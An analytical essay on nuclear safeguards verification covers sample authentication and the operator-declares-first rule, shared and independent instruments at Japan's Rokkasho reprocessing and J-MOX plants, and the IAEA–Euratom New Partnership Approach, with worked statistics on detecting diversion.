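The IAEA's Automatic Sampling Authentication System makes it much harder to tamper with samples. Inspectors load their own empty jugs into a feeding machine, and the inspectorates' own detectors, separate from the operator's, record when each jug passes certain points on its way to the bench and back to the inspectors' laboratory. If the bench is 300 metres from the laboratory, the trip between them should take about 15 seconds, so a 30-second stop to dilute the sample would triple the travel time. The system also checks that each sampling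 point is still connected to the declared bench, because a genuine sample from the wrong tank would mislead inspectors as badly as a diluted one.

The system can't make samples unpredictable. The operator sends the jugs on a schedule that the inspectorates supply. Johnson and Ehinger write that sampling takes considerable advance planning, a serious limitation for a safeguards approach that depends on random samples at short notice. The benches can sample only a limited number of vessels at once, so inspectors can't take enough random samples at the monthly stocktaking. Instead, they verify the inventory when most of the material is in tanks they can check, about every ten days, with fewer samples each time.

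This limits how long a loss can go unnoticed, but an operator who knows the sampling date could, for example, keep a tank short for nine days and refill it from elsewhere on the tenth. The continuous tank records should show the refill, which is one reason to use samples and monitoring together.

Inspectors also need to know what happens to a sample before anyone measures it. At Karlsruhe, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering its samples before analysis. The filters removed undissolved particles of fuel, so the operator's measurements left out the plutonium in those particles. Ehinger and Johnson don't suggest bad faith, but the charts could have agreed with one another and still omitted that plutonium.

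The IAEA and the Japanese authority analyse their Rokkasho samples in a laboratory on site. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, all from the plant's operating company, write in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2023) that there are too many samples to ship elsewhere if the laboratory fails while the plant is running.

The operator's own laboratory analyses thousands of samples, and the inspectorates also check its work. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes joint reviews that began in 2012. Experts from the IAEA and the State side read the laboratory's quality documents, watched demonstrations and compared its results with those of other laboratories. Such reviews are good at finding careless work, but a dishonest laboratory could analyse the comparison samples correctly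 and misreport the others.

Another kind of check does not use the tank volume. *Fuel reprocessing data validation using the isotope correlation technique* combines a sample's ratio of plutonium to uranium with regularities in how isotopes build up in a reactor, and presents this as an independent check on the plant's input measurement. In outline, inspectors take the manufacturer's figure for the uranium in the new fuel, subtract what the reactor used up, and multiply the remainder by the measured ratio to get the amount of plutonium. To pass this check, an operator who had falsified the tank's calibration would also have to falsify the sample or the manufacturer's figure.

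### Why the operator declares first

As with the drum on the scale, an operator who knows the inspector's result can exploit the measurement error, so the policy Tolk and Zendel set out withholds the IAEA's data until the operator has made its declaration. Johnson and Ehinger apply the rule to the State authority too, because it might pass the result to the operator.

A simple example shows how much the order matters. Suppose the operator declares the plutonium in a batch and the inspector measures it, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.03 kg. The standard deviation of the difference is

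$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.042 \text{ kg}$$

and an alarm limit of three standard deviations is 0.127 kg. An honest operator would set off a false alarm about once in 370 batches.

Suppose a dishonest operator has measured a batch so often that it knows the true mass exactly. It declares 0.12 kg more, to cover plutonium it has taken. If it hasn't seen the inspector's result, the difference between its declaration and the inspector's measurement will average 0.12 kg, just below the limit. The inspector's measurement will be low enough to push the difference over the limit about 40 per cent of the time.

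If the operator has seen the inspector's result, it can declare exactly 0.12 kg more each time without triggering the alarm. Since the inspector's errors average out to about zero, the operator then overstates the plutonium by an average of about 0.12 kg per batch.

Over ten batches, an operator who declares first has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding every alarm, while one who declares second avoids every alarm and hides about 1.2 kg.

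Inspectors can respond by adding up the differences. If the errors are independent from batch to batch, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches, so the limit for ten is $3 \times 0.042 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.40$ kg. A total of 1.2 kg is far above this, so the operator has to be more modest and overstate each batch by 0.04 kg:

| Overstatement per batch | Has the operator seen the inspector's result? | Alarm on a single batch | At least one alarm in ten batches | Alarm on the ten-batch total |
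|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 kg | No | 40% | More than 99% | Almost certain |
| 0.12 kg | Yes | Never | Never | Certain |
| 0.04 kg | No | 0.2% | 2% | 49% |
| 0.04 kg | Yes | Never | Never | Never |

Adding up the differences therefore reduces how much the operator can hide, but an operator who declares second still runs no risk. To hide 8 kg, one significant quantity, it would have to spread the material over nearly 4,000 batches.

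That figure depends on the errors being random. If they were entirely systematic, the uncertainty of the total would grow in proportion to the number of batches. The limit for ten would be 1.27 kg, the operator could again hide 1.2 kg, and 63 batches would be enough to hide 8 kg. Real measurements have both kinds of error, so the true number is somewhere in between. Suzuki and Burr encountered the same difficulty in their simulations of slow theft.

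The rule is easy to apply to a sample that the inspectors analyse themselves, but it can't work for the 80 tanks where they receive a copy of the operator's signal. The operator has already seen those readings, so comparing its declaration with them shows only whether it reported what its instruments displayed.

The rule also makes speed important, because inspectors at a large plant want to compare results quickly but can't release theirs until the operator has finished. Johnson and Ehinger therefore ask that the operator's accounting system be as fast and responsive as possible.

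### When one party controls every source

Cross-checking fails if one party controls everything that inspectors compare. Suppose an operator takes 2 per cent of the plutonium from a stream that passes through three tanks, and replaces the lost volume with acid. If it controls the instruments on all three tanks and the laboratory that analyses the samples, it can report the figures the tanks would have shown without the theft. The transfers would match, the patterns would look normal and the concentrations would agree. Data from a fourth tank under the same control would not help inspectors detect the theft.

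Suzuki and Burr used equations to predict normal readings. A forger could use the same equations to calculate what each falsified instrument should show. A good model of the plant therefore helps inspectors only while at least one reading is outside the operator's control.

Inspectors can look for such readings by asking who could change each one. At Rokkasho, the operator's tank signals and laboratory results count as one source because the same company controls both. The IAEA's own instruments on 12 tanks and the samples it tracks to its laboratory are separate sources, if their protections hold. The fuel manufacturer's record is another source, but the IAEA assumes an adversary operator backed by the State, and the State could order a manufacturer in the same country to change its figure too.

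## Joint use at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant and what it cost

Rokkasho is the largest test so far of shared instruments. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), which owns the plant, designed it to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. JNFL expects 3.2 tonnes of plutonium from every 400 tonnes of fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). A year at full capacity would therefore yield about 6.4 tonnes. By the 1 per cent benchmark, the yearly plutonium balance would be uncertain by 64 kg, or eight significant quantities.

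Planners recognized early that measurement alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at a plant of this size. Johnson and Ehinger write that continuous process monitoring therefore became the main part of the approach. Inspectors would follow the material from the fuel ponds to the finished plutonium product and check that the plant was running as declared, which takes instruments in almost every part of the plant.

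### What the LASCAR forum recommended

When the IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, its only models were Karlsruhe and the larger Tokai plant, which handled only about 100 tonnes of fuel a year. Specialists abroad doubted that the agency could cope. From 1988 to 1992, an international forum on large-scale reprocessing, known as LASCAR, worked on the hardest problems, largely at Japan's expense. More than 50 experts took part, from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA.

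The forum preferred instruments that belonged to the inspectors. But because money and space were limited, it accepted that the IAEA might want to use the operator's instruments and would sometimes have to. The IAEA then had to authenticate them properly. The forum also recommended unattended monitoring, computerized data collection and a laboratory for inspectors on the site.

Ehinger and Johnson's accounts of this advice don't quite match. Their summary of the findings puts independent instruments first. Later they write that LASCAR recommended joint-use systems, "and preferably operator systems", to save money and because space and access were limited. A year later they left out the preference for operator systems and wrote only of sharing "where possible" between the IAEA and the State, and in some instances with the operator. Most likely, the experts favored independence in principle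 but expected equipment to be shared in a crowded plant. Some of the measures turned out to be more expensive and technically harder than anyone at the forum had anticipated.

### Who shares which instruments

Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems at Rokkasho, which together produce hundreds of signals. They describe the equipment under 19 headings. One of these is the software that analyses the tank data, and the other 18 divide as follows:

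| Who uses it | Number of headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA and State | 12 | Cameras and radiation detectors at the fuel ponds; pressure gauges on 12 tanks; the measuring station for canisters of plutonium product; the tracking of samples |
| IAEA, State and operator | 5 | Signals from 80 tanks; 142 neutron detectors on glove boxes; counters for waste crates and for the empty metal cladding of dissolved fuel |
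| IAEA alone | 1 | A portable scale and radiation detector for uranium product |

The operator has no share in the instruments that check the finished plutonium. Rokkasho turns its plutonium into mixed oxide (MOX), a powder of plutonium and uranium oxides. An empty canister first goes into the inspectors' measuring station, where a load cell weighs it and a camera reads its number. The plant then loads the canister with three cans of powder, and the canister returns to the station. The load cell, accurate to 0.042 per cent, weighs it again while neutron counters measure the plutonium. More neutron detectors and eight cameras track the canisters along the corridors to the store, where another set of detectors and cameras monitors them.

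Even this station relies on the operator's analysis for the plutonium's mixture of isotopes, which the system needs to calculate a mass of plutonium from a neutron count. Three gamma-ray detectors in the station then check that mixture.

The waste counters depend on such figures more heavily. They count neutrons from curium-244, which accompanies plutonium in spent fuel, and work out the plutonium from a ratio:

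$$m_{\text{Pu}} = m_{\text{Cm}} \times \left(\frac{\text{Pu}}{\text{Cm}}\right)$$

For the leftover cladding, the inspectors' laboratory measures the ratio in the dissolved fuel. The calculation is right only if the undissolved scraps have the same ratio, and specialists were still debating in 2009 whether they do. For one type of waste crate, the operator supplies the ratio based on which building the crate came from. If the true ratio were twice the declared one, the calculation would give half the actual amount of plutonium, even if nobody had tampered with the counter. Authenticating such an instrument therefore also means checking every number that goes into its calculation.

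### Two ways to monitor a tank

Rokkasho has two systems for monitoring the solution in its tanks. The first covers the 12 tanks that matter most for safeguards. The IAEA and the State share high-accuracy pressure gauges there, independent of the operator's, and the system authenticates the data it sends to the inspectors' computer. During commissioning, the system measured volume to within 0.05 per cent.

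These gauges are independent, but the tubes they connect to are part of the tank. A leak in a dip tube, or a change in the air that bubbles through it, would make even a genuine gauge read wrong. Extra instruments therefore check the airflow on the two most critical tanks, where the plant measures the plutonium entering and leaving the process for its accounts.

The second system covers 80 other tanks, mainly with ordinary industrial pressure sensors that serve the operator. The signal splits after the sensor, and one copy goes to an inspectors' cabinet in each building and from there to their computer. As with the copying device at Springfields, any fault in the sensor, accidental or deliberate, appears in both copies. Inspectors have to make up for this with portable gauges, surprise tests and comparisons between neighbouring tanks.

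The input tank best illustrates the reason for the difference. All the dissolved fuel passes through it, and the only earlier figure for its plutonium comes from the reactor's calculations, which Ehinger and Johnson name as a source of discrepancies. If the gauge there read 0.05 per cent low all year, the plant could process 3.2 kg of unrecorded plutonium, less than half a significant quantity. An error of 0.5 per cent would hide 32 kg, or four significant quantities. A false reading from a tank halfway along the process is less dangerous, because inspectors can compare it with readings from the tanks on either side.

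Grading the protection this way saved the cost of 80 more high-accuracy gauges. But because JNFL knows which tanks have which gauges, a dishonest operator would know exactly where the protection is weakest. The arrangement is sound only if the 12 trusted tanks and the inspectors' samples limit what anyone could gain by falsifying readings from the other 80. Suzuki and Burr's simulations suggest that the trusted tanks and samples do this for large, sudden removals but not dependably for slow ones.

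### A laboratory for two inspectorates

The IAEA and the Japanese authority also share a laboratory at the plant for analysing their samples, as LASCAR had recommended. Its results are as good as those from the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna and arrive much sooner. Analysts can work with larger samples because the samples don't have to be dried for shipping to Austria. Analysts can also return the leftovers to the plant's process. The operator has fewer samples to prepare and less shipping paperwork.

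Sharing a laboratory raises the same problems as sharing a gauge. Each inspectorate has to reach a result it can defend, so the inspectorates need unbroken custody of the samples, control over the measuring instruments and software, and rules on which results the IAEA passes to the State. Ehinger and Johnson add that such a laboratory can be expensive to build and run, and that the parties should agree early on how to share the cost.

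Because the plant can't run without this laboratory, JNFL has agreed with the IAEA and the Japanese authority to prepare its own laboratory as a back-up for safeguards analysis. Kikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that JNFL designed that laboratory for process control and its own accounts, and that authenticating the samples and procedures will be difficult. If the inspectors' laboratory failed, their figures for plutonium concentration would come from the operator's building and perhaps the operator's instruments, so the back-up would be weakest for the measurement that most needs to be independent of the operator.

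### The instrument that was not worth authenticating

The inspectors were originally going to share the operator's Waste Drum Assay System, which counts neutrons and gamma rays to measure plutonium in drums of lightly contaminated waste from the MOX conversion process. They abandoned joint use because, as Ehinger and Johnson put it, "the cost of authenticating the system could not be justified".

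The operator still uses the machine for its declarations. Inspectors choose drums at random and remeasure them with the IAEA's standard portable gamma-ray detector, mounted on a trolley. Each measurement takes about 15 minutes. The software can estimate the plutonium content without the operator's figure for the isotopes, so in this respect the trolley system is more independent of the operator than the elaborate station for product canisters.

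The detector should be able to register less than 1 gram of plutonium, so removing 8 kg in amounts too small to detect would take more than 8,000 drums. The real sensitivity is lower, because 1 extra gram is harder to notice in a drum that properly contains 10, but removing the plutonium this way would still be slow and conspicuous.

The portable detector is practical here because inspectors can bring it to the drums on a convenient day and measure only a few from each batch. They can't bring a gauge to a tank of radioactive solution inside a sealed cell, and nobody can hold the solution there until they arrive. Authentication is therefore most valuable where the material keeps moving or inspectors can't reach it. For waste in drums, paying for an inspector's time can be cheaper.

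### What it cost to add authentication late

Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho had little or no authentication in their original design, and adding it later raised their total cost significantly. Johnson and Ehinger write that data from unattended systems should be as trustworthy as banks and intelligence agencies expect their own sensitive information to be. Meeting that standard could involve protective conduit for cables, cameras or motion sensors to guard an instrument, and portable equipment to test cables and pressure gauges, in addition to the usual enclosures, encryption and delays before others can see the data.

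Little of this is unusual, but much of it is hard to add to a finished building. Ehinger and Johnson note from experience at Tokai that installing data lines in an existing plant is nearly impossible.

The IAEA received JNFL's preliminary design very early, unlike at West Valley, where it arrived too late. But it couldn't yet say what it needed, because it had not settled its own approach to a plant of this size. By the time it could, JNFL's contracts made the design very difficult to change. The inspectors' central computer system also started late, and JNFL had to change the format of its declarations and the way it sent them, both at considerable expense. So besides seeing the drawings early, the inspectorate has to know its requirements before the operator signs contracts with its suppliers.

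Neither review gives a figure for the extra cost, and the published reasons for the rising cost of the whole project don't help to isolate it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) lists the reasons that NuRO, the Japanese body responsible for reprocessing, gave for the latest increase: safety regulation, upkeep during the delay, measures for stable operation and new economic data. Safeguards equipment isn't among them, but most of it was in place long before the increase.

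The claim that authentication was expensive therefore rests on the judgement of specialists. The 2009 and 2010 reviews count as one judgement, because they have the same two writers and share many sentences. The claim is still plausible, and the case of the waste drum machine supports it, because the parties considered the price and decided not to pay it.

Besides money, each system takes staff time to write its requirements and to install, test and maintain it. Ehinger and Johnson single out the cameras, whose recordings take inspectors a great deal of time to review even with better software. They suggest that a more inventive automatic system could have done the job in many of the difficult areas.

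### Would it have been cheaper for the IAEA to own everything?

Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it "might have been more practical and less expensive" for the IAEA to own and control the measuring and monitoring equipment, because authentication would have cost less. They highly recommend that the operator, the State and the IAEA each have independent systems wherever possible. In 2010 they wrote, more cautiously, that solely owned systems "may be a better choice when possible".

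They also limit this advice, because the physical constraints of a plant will always force the parties to share some systems. Even the tank gauges that are independent of the operator rely on shared dip tubes. Rokkasho also has only one network of sampling benches and pneumatic pipes, and a second one for inspectors would have meant duplicating equipment in six buildings.

Johnson and Ehinger write that safeguards equipment for a large commercial plant costs more than the IAEA can afford, so the State and the operator have to share the burden. If so, the IAEA could hardly have bought everything itself, even if that had been cheaper overall. The two points are compatible if others pay for instruments that the IAEA then owns and controls. Who pays would not affect whether the data are trustworthy, as long as the IAEA controls who can open the instruments.

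Sole IAEA ownership would have avoided only some of the work, mainly splitting signals from operator equipment, approving another party's repairs and controlling who sees which data. An IAEA gauge that runs unattended in JNFL's building still needs an enclosure, signed data and inspection visits. Johnson and Ehinger want third-party vulnerability tests for every system, shared or not.

The advice also depends on where the plant is. Rokkasho is in a remote part of northern Japan, far from Vienna, so the IAEA relied heavily on unattended equipment. Ehinger and Johnson suggest that the agency could rely more on inspectors at a plant that was easier to reach, and they call well-trained on-site inspectors the most valuable resource.

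JNFL has described the same experience more favourably. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), by staff of JNFL and the American company Orano Federal Services, explains that JNFL studied how to build inspection needs into the process design to reduce the cost of installing and maintaining equipment. JNFL adopted signal splitting to give inspectors the data they needed, based on these studies and its experience of introducing safeguards into a new plant.

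The two accounts probably describe different costs. Splitting a signal spares the operator a second sensor, another hole in a wall and another device to maintain. The IAEA later pays at least part of the cost of the enclosures, vulnerability studies and visits that make the split signal trustworthy. An operator could therefore save money even if the arrangement costs more in total. Without figures from either side, outsiders can't tell whether this happened at Rokkasho.

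### The plan for J-MOX

J-MOX, the plant next door, will turn Rokkasho's powder into fuel assemblies on a fully automated line, handling up to 130 tonnes of heavy metal a year. In *J-MOX Project*, Chew, Emmer and colleagues write on behalf of the IAEA, the Japanese authority and JNFL that the plant will have more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, with "extensive" joint use. Each system will belong to one of the three parties, which will also maintain it.

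The parties drafted the approach in 2006, before Ehinger and Johnson published their advice to own instruments separately wherever possible, and they kept joint use when they began revising the approach after construction resumed in 2022. They did change how they organize the sharing. A joint technical committee of the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and JNFL has met since early 2006, and it must approve the requirements, designs, test plans and test results for every shared system before work moves to the next stage. The parties are also standardizing components and data software so that equipment from different suppliers fits together. JNFL has led the IAEA's team through three-dimensional models of the plant to choose places for instruments before the rooms are built.

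Despite early planning, sharing equipment at Rokkasho remains difficult. Inspectors will also use JNFL's system for measuring plutonium left in the glove boxes, and around 2024 the IAEA still had to work out how to split the system's signals securely and authenticate the data. Los Alamos National Laboratory is developing the system under contract to JNFL. The IAEA has asked the United States to let the same laboratory help it find a cheaper way to share the system without losing control over authentication. This makes engineering sense because nobody knows the detectors better, but a laboratory that designs an operator's instrument is poorly placed to be the outside party that tests whether the operator could falsify its data.

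Planning early also causes problems when the plant is late. JNFL began building J-MOX in October 2010 and meant to finish in 2012. Construction stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and work on the main building resumed only in September 2022. The IAEA had based its budget on the original date, so it had to recalculate the budget for ten years of inflation. Chew and colleagues warn that further delay could leave equipment ageing in storage and software out of date before the plant opens. They worry less about cameras, which the IAEA can send to other plants.

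### How far anyone has tested the approach

Safeguards at Rokkasho began on 31 March 2006, the year JNFL started test operations. During commissioning, the IAEA and its partners calibrated the instruments with real plutonium. For example, technicians put known amounts into the glove boxes and adjusted the neutron detectors to match. In 2008 the IAEA approved an integrated safeguards approach for Rokkasho. *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* (Johnson, Iwamoto et al., 2016) calls the plant a successful example of collaboration. That is a fair description of how three parties agreed on a very complicated system, but it is not evidence of how the system performs in commercial operation.

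Rokkasho has never operated commercially. Problems with the furnace that melts radioactive waste into glass halted the tests for about three and a half years, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). JNFL's official target is to complete the plant by the end of March 2027, and Kansai Electric Power's June progress report, *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況について* (2026), gives the same date. But on 7 September 2026 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority was still asking JNFL for work on its amended design application, pre-completion test runs and inspection plan, according to the regulator's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026). J-MOX is further behind, with completion targeted for the financial year that ends in March 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*.

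The shared instruments have therefore worked with nuclear material during tests, but they have not run for years at full throughput. Commercial operation would show whether inspectors can keep up with hundreds of signals and take enough samples from a continuous flow, and how willing an operator is to wait for IAEA technicians while a stopped plant loses money. Much of the equipment at Rokkasho dates from before 2006, so some of it will probably need replacing before commercial operation begins, as Chew and colleagues fear for J-MOX.

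Under JNFL's January 2026 plan, the plant would process its first 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028. It would reach 400 tonnes a year, half its design capacity, in the financial year beginning April 2030.

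## Sharing instruments between the IAEA and Euratom

At Rokkasho the IAEA shares instruments with the plant's operator and with the authority of the State that promised not to divert the plutonium. In the European Union its partner is Euratom, which sends its own inspectors into the same plants to look for the same losses. For about fifteen years the two inspectorates duplicated much of their work, although their tasks were similar enough that they should have been able to divide it.

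### Bookkeepers and auditors

Euratom's founding treaty of 1957 gave it the right to inspect its members' nuclear plants, more than ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's first Director General, the American Sterling Cole, unsuccessfully fought his own government's decision to accept this. He argued that it amounted to self-inspection, undermined the IAEA's main task and would lead other regions to demand the same right.

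The Soviet Union raised a similar objection when it negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States. *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), an intelligence note to the Acting Secretary of State, reported that Moscow wanted the treaty's safeguards article to name only the IAEA. But West Germany and Italy didn't want IAEA inspectors in their plants, partly because some inspectors might be Soviet nationals.

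Bunn (2006), who led the American side in the informal talks, writes in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that the compromise came from an official of the US arms control agency. Euratom's inspectors would do the basic work, like a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA would check it periodically, like outside accountants. Bunn and his Soviet counterparts based a draft partly on this idea. Neither side had authority to change its position, so each delegation reported the draft to its capital as the other side's proposal. The final treaty doesn't mention Euratom, but it lets States conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States".

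Euratom and seven of its member States signed such an agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, and it entered into force in February 1977. The text, IAEA's *INFCIRC/193* (1973), follows the model agreement closely. It repeats the duties to make independent measurements and to avoid unnecessary duplication, with Euratom's system in place of the State's. Under the agreement's protocol, Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps the central accounts and sends the figures to the IAEA.

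### Two teams in one plant

Under the protocol, the IAEA inspects at the same time as Euratom, and IAEA inspectors only observe Euratom's inspectors wherever this is enough for the IAEA's purposes. They can do more if it is essential and urgent and nobody could have foreseen the need. Specialists called this the observation regime. In some types of plant, the two inspectorates instead formed joint teams.

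Observation is weak independent evidence. An IAEA inspector who watches a Euratom inspector weigh a drum and write down 300 kg can't tell from that whether the scale is accurate. The protocol partly addresses this by requiring the two inspectorates to agree in advance how to select items at random and how to check the measuring standards, so an attentive observer could know that Euratom hadn't picked a convenient drum or used a doubtful reference weight. The IAEA also receives Euratom's working papers for inspections that IAEA staff attend. Watching Euratom's inspectors still gives the IAEA better evidence than it had at West Valley, where its inspectors mostly watched the operator's own staff.

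However, observation saved almost no labour. The agreement measures inspection effort in person-days, and a person-day is any day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. An inspector who watches a weighing therefore uses as much of the IAEA's inspection effort as one who does it.

*Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that joint teams at two plants making mixed oxide fuel took 650 and 400 person-days of the IAEA's time a year. Observation at a plant making ordinary low-enriched uranium fuel took 450. These were extreme cases, but together they took 1,500 person-days, about half of the roughly 3,000 that the IAEA spent each year in the States covered by the agreement.

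The two inspectorates also analysed samples separately. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples during inspections in Euratom countries. Thorstensen and Chitumbo had no count of Euratom's samples, but they assume it took at least as many, for a total of more than 600. They roughly estimate that half that number would have been enough. The inspectorates were also developing two different video surveillance systems.

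The protocol was supposed to prevent the two organisations from duplicating inspections. But when they reviewed their arrangements in 1991, they concluded that the IAEA was using far more inspectors in Euratom countries than elsewhere, even though Euratom was already inspecting the same plants.

### One job, one person

A working group began looking for a better arrangement in September 1991. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and Antonio Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels. It ended the observation and joint-team regimes and had four main elements:

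- The inspectorates would use common instruments, methods and procedures, and would replace inspectors with equipment where possible.
- One inspector would do each job, under the principle "one job, one person", with quality control so that both inspectorates could rely on the result.
- They would share laboratories, so that they could take, ship and analyse fewer samples.
- They would cooperate on research and on training inspectors.

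Of these, "one job, one person" matters most for the independence of the IAEA's findings. Under the observation regime, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors at work. Now the IAEA might use a reading that a Euratom inspector took with no IAEA inspector present, so the quality control has to make up for that absence.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo don't describe the quality control in detail, but a simple example shows what it could achieve. Suppose a Euratom inspector weighs 50 drums and misreports five of them. If an IAEA inspector then reweighs ten of the 50, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is 69 per cent:

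$$1 - \binom{45}{10} \Big/ \binom{50}{10} \approx 0.69$$

Reweighing 20 drums raises the chance to 93 per cent. This takes much less work than reweighing all 50, but it works only if the IAEA chooses the drums after Euratom has recorded its results and the IAEA has its own reason to trust the scale.

### How the IAEA kept its own conclusion

When Blix presented the partnership to the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 1992, he said that a genuine partnership would be acceptable but arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would not. He said the IAEA would need access to all necessary information, and would have to be able to reach independent conclusions and meet its own safeguards goals.

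The arrangements for ordinary nuclear power reactors show how the IAEA tried to meet this condition. They covered 40 light-water reactors that used no mixed oxide fuel. Each had one full stocktaking a year and three quarterly inspections in between. A single inspector from either organisation could carry out the quarterly inspections, so Euratom staff might install or collect a surveillance camera with nobody from the IAEA present.

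The camera sat in a sealed unit that protected it and its recordings from tampering, but the seal didn't show where the camera was. Someone could have set up a genuine camera with its seals intact in front of a different fuel pond or in an empty room, and its recordings would still have been authentic. The inspectorates therefore fitted the units with devices that indicated their location, so that the IAEA could confirm where Euratom had installed and removed them.

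This evidence doesn't depend on Euratom's word, but it has limits. A location device can confirm that a unit was in the right place, but reviewers would have to judge from the pictures whether the lens pointed at the fuel. Thorstensen and Chitumbo also report that one surveillance system still had no device to indicate tampering, though engineers were then developing one.

The two inspectorates reviewed the camera recordings together in Luxembourg, where Euratom's inspectorate is based, so the IAEA did not have to rely on Euratom's summary. The IAEA's reviewers could pause on a doubtful image, compare it with the operator's declared movements and disagree with their Euratom colleagues. Joint review was probably the most important precaution, because if the IAEA had received only a note reporting "nothing unusual", it would have delegated the work in the way Blix had ruled out.

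### What the partnership saved

The IAEA's inspection effort in the States under the agreement fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give separate figures for three plants:

| Plant | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | One inspector for each interim inspection |
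| First mixed oxide fuel plant | About 650 | 330 | Plant not fully operating |
| Second mixed oxide fuel plant | About 410 | 290 (in 1993) | 150 expected once all equipment was in place |

The partnership accounts for only part of the reduction, because two large plants also shut down in the same period. Inspection effort at the three plants in the table fell by 825 person-days, a little under half of the total fall of 1,800. The other 975 came partly from the closures and partly from changes at other plants, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo don't separate the two. Even the 825 may overstate the partnership's effect, since a plant that is not fully operating has less material to inspect.

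The German plant gives the clearest evidence, but sharing work can't account for all of its savings. If two inspectorates stop duplicating each other's work and split it equally, each one's effort falls by half. That explains at most 225 of the 385 person-days saved. The rest probably came from carrying out fewer inspections, since Thorstensen and Chitumbo write that the IAEA limited itself mainly to those its own criteria required.

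Euratom reviewed the partnership in 1997, after five years, and repeated the 1991 finding that the old regimes had wasted the IAEA's resources. It also said that joint teams had very often followed "one job, one person" informally before 1992, so the partnership partly made an existing practice official and added quality control. Both organisations were judging an arrangement they had designed, so an outside audit would be stronger evidence.

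Operators also benefited, since they dealt with one set of procedures instead of conflicting demands from two inspectorates and spent less time on inspections. In return, they had to give better advance information about production and shipments. The IAEA used some of the effort it saved to inspect the newly independent States of the former Soviet Union.

### A partner that belongs to the inspected States

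The partnership did not remove Cole's old objection. Euratom is an institution of the States whose plants it inspects, and the IAEA treats a State and its authorities as possible adversaries when it plans safeguards. If the IAEA relied on a measurement by Japan's State authority to conclude that Japan had diverted nothing, few people would call that conclusion independent. It is fair to ask why a Euratom measurement should be different.

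Euratom is a safer partner for the IAEA than a national authority because no single government controls it. Its inspectors are permanent European officials of many nationalities, so a government that wanted to hide a diversion could not simply order them to cooperate and would have to deceive or recruit them. The other member States would also have good reason to expose a neighbour that was secretly making a bomb. But this offers no protection if several member States acted together, or against the milder failure of officials hesitating to report an embarrassing discrepancy in a powerful member State.

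The accountants' answer is stronger because it doesn't require the IAEA to decide whether Euratom is neutral. An auditor can work with a company's bookkeepers without trusting them, as long as the auditor chooses which entries to check and sees the original evidence. On this view, Euratom's neutrality matters little as long as the location devices, sealed cameras, random rechecks and joint review are in place, but without those checks the IAEA would be accepting the word of a body that the inspected States had created.

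Cole's fear of a precedent was partly justified. Brazil and Argentina set up ABACC in 1991, and the IAEA also verifies there. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought that elements of the partnership could work in other regions that had the technical capabilities. A region with excellent laboratories would meet that condition even if its inspectorate deferred to its governments, so the IAEA would also need the checks it kept in Europe.

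### From 1992 to the 2025 regulation

By the beginning of 2010 the IAEA had introduced integrated safeguards across the European Union, which allow fewer routine inspections in States where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards*, report that the IAEA and Euratom then revised their partnership approaches for the main types of plant. In 2011 their senior managers set up a joint group to find ways for the IAEA to make better use of Euratom's system.

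The IAEA was also moving toward planning safeguards for each State as a whole rather than plant by plant, and the Commission suggested that a matching concept for regions might help. The proposal makes some sense because Euratom keeps one account for many countries. But it again raises the difficulty that the more the IAEA adjusts its effort to the quality of a regional system, the more it needs to test that quality itself.

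Joint work was still normal in 2016. Euratom carried out 1,167 on-site inspections that year, about 60 per cent of them with the IAEA, and the two shared the costs of verification equipment.

Some of that equipment comes from the Commission. *The European Commission Cooperative Support Programme* (Gonçalves, Abousahl and colleagues, 2014) lists six instruments from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that the IAEA had recently approved for inspections. One of them, COMPUCEA, measures the concentration and enrichment of uranium at the plant, so inspectors don't have to wait for results from a distant laboratory. The two inspectorates used it together during stocktaking at European fuel plants, and the IAEA then adopted it elsewhere. Another is a seal with an internal pattern that inspectors read with ultrasound and a metal link that breaks if someone removes the seal. Inspectors had installed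 about 900 of these seals around the world by 2014, and both inspectorates used versions of them.

This arrangement avoids the duplication of the 1980s, but it gives the Commission two roles. One of its directorates is the IAEA's partner in the plants, while another designs instruments that the IAEA uses to check that partner's findings. Gonçalves and colleagues report that the ultrasonic seals went through a vulnerability assessment before approval. How reassuring this is depends on who did the assessment, because the Joint Research Centre could hardly test its own seals independently. The roles were reversed for the new COMPUCEA software, which the IAEA was developing and the Commission was to validate before either side used it.

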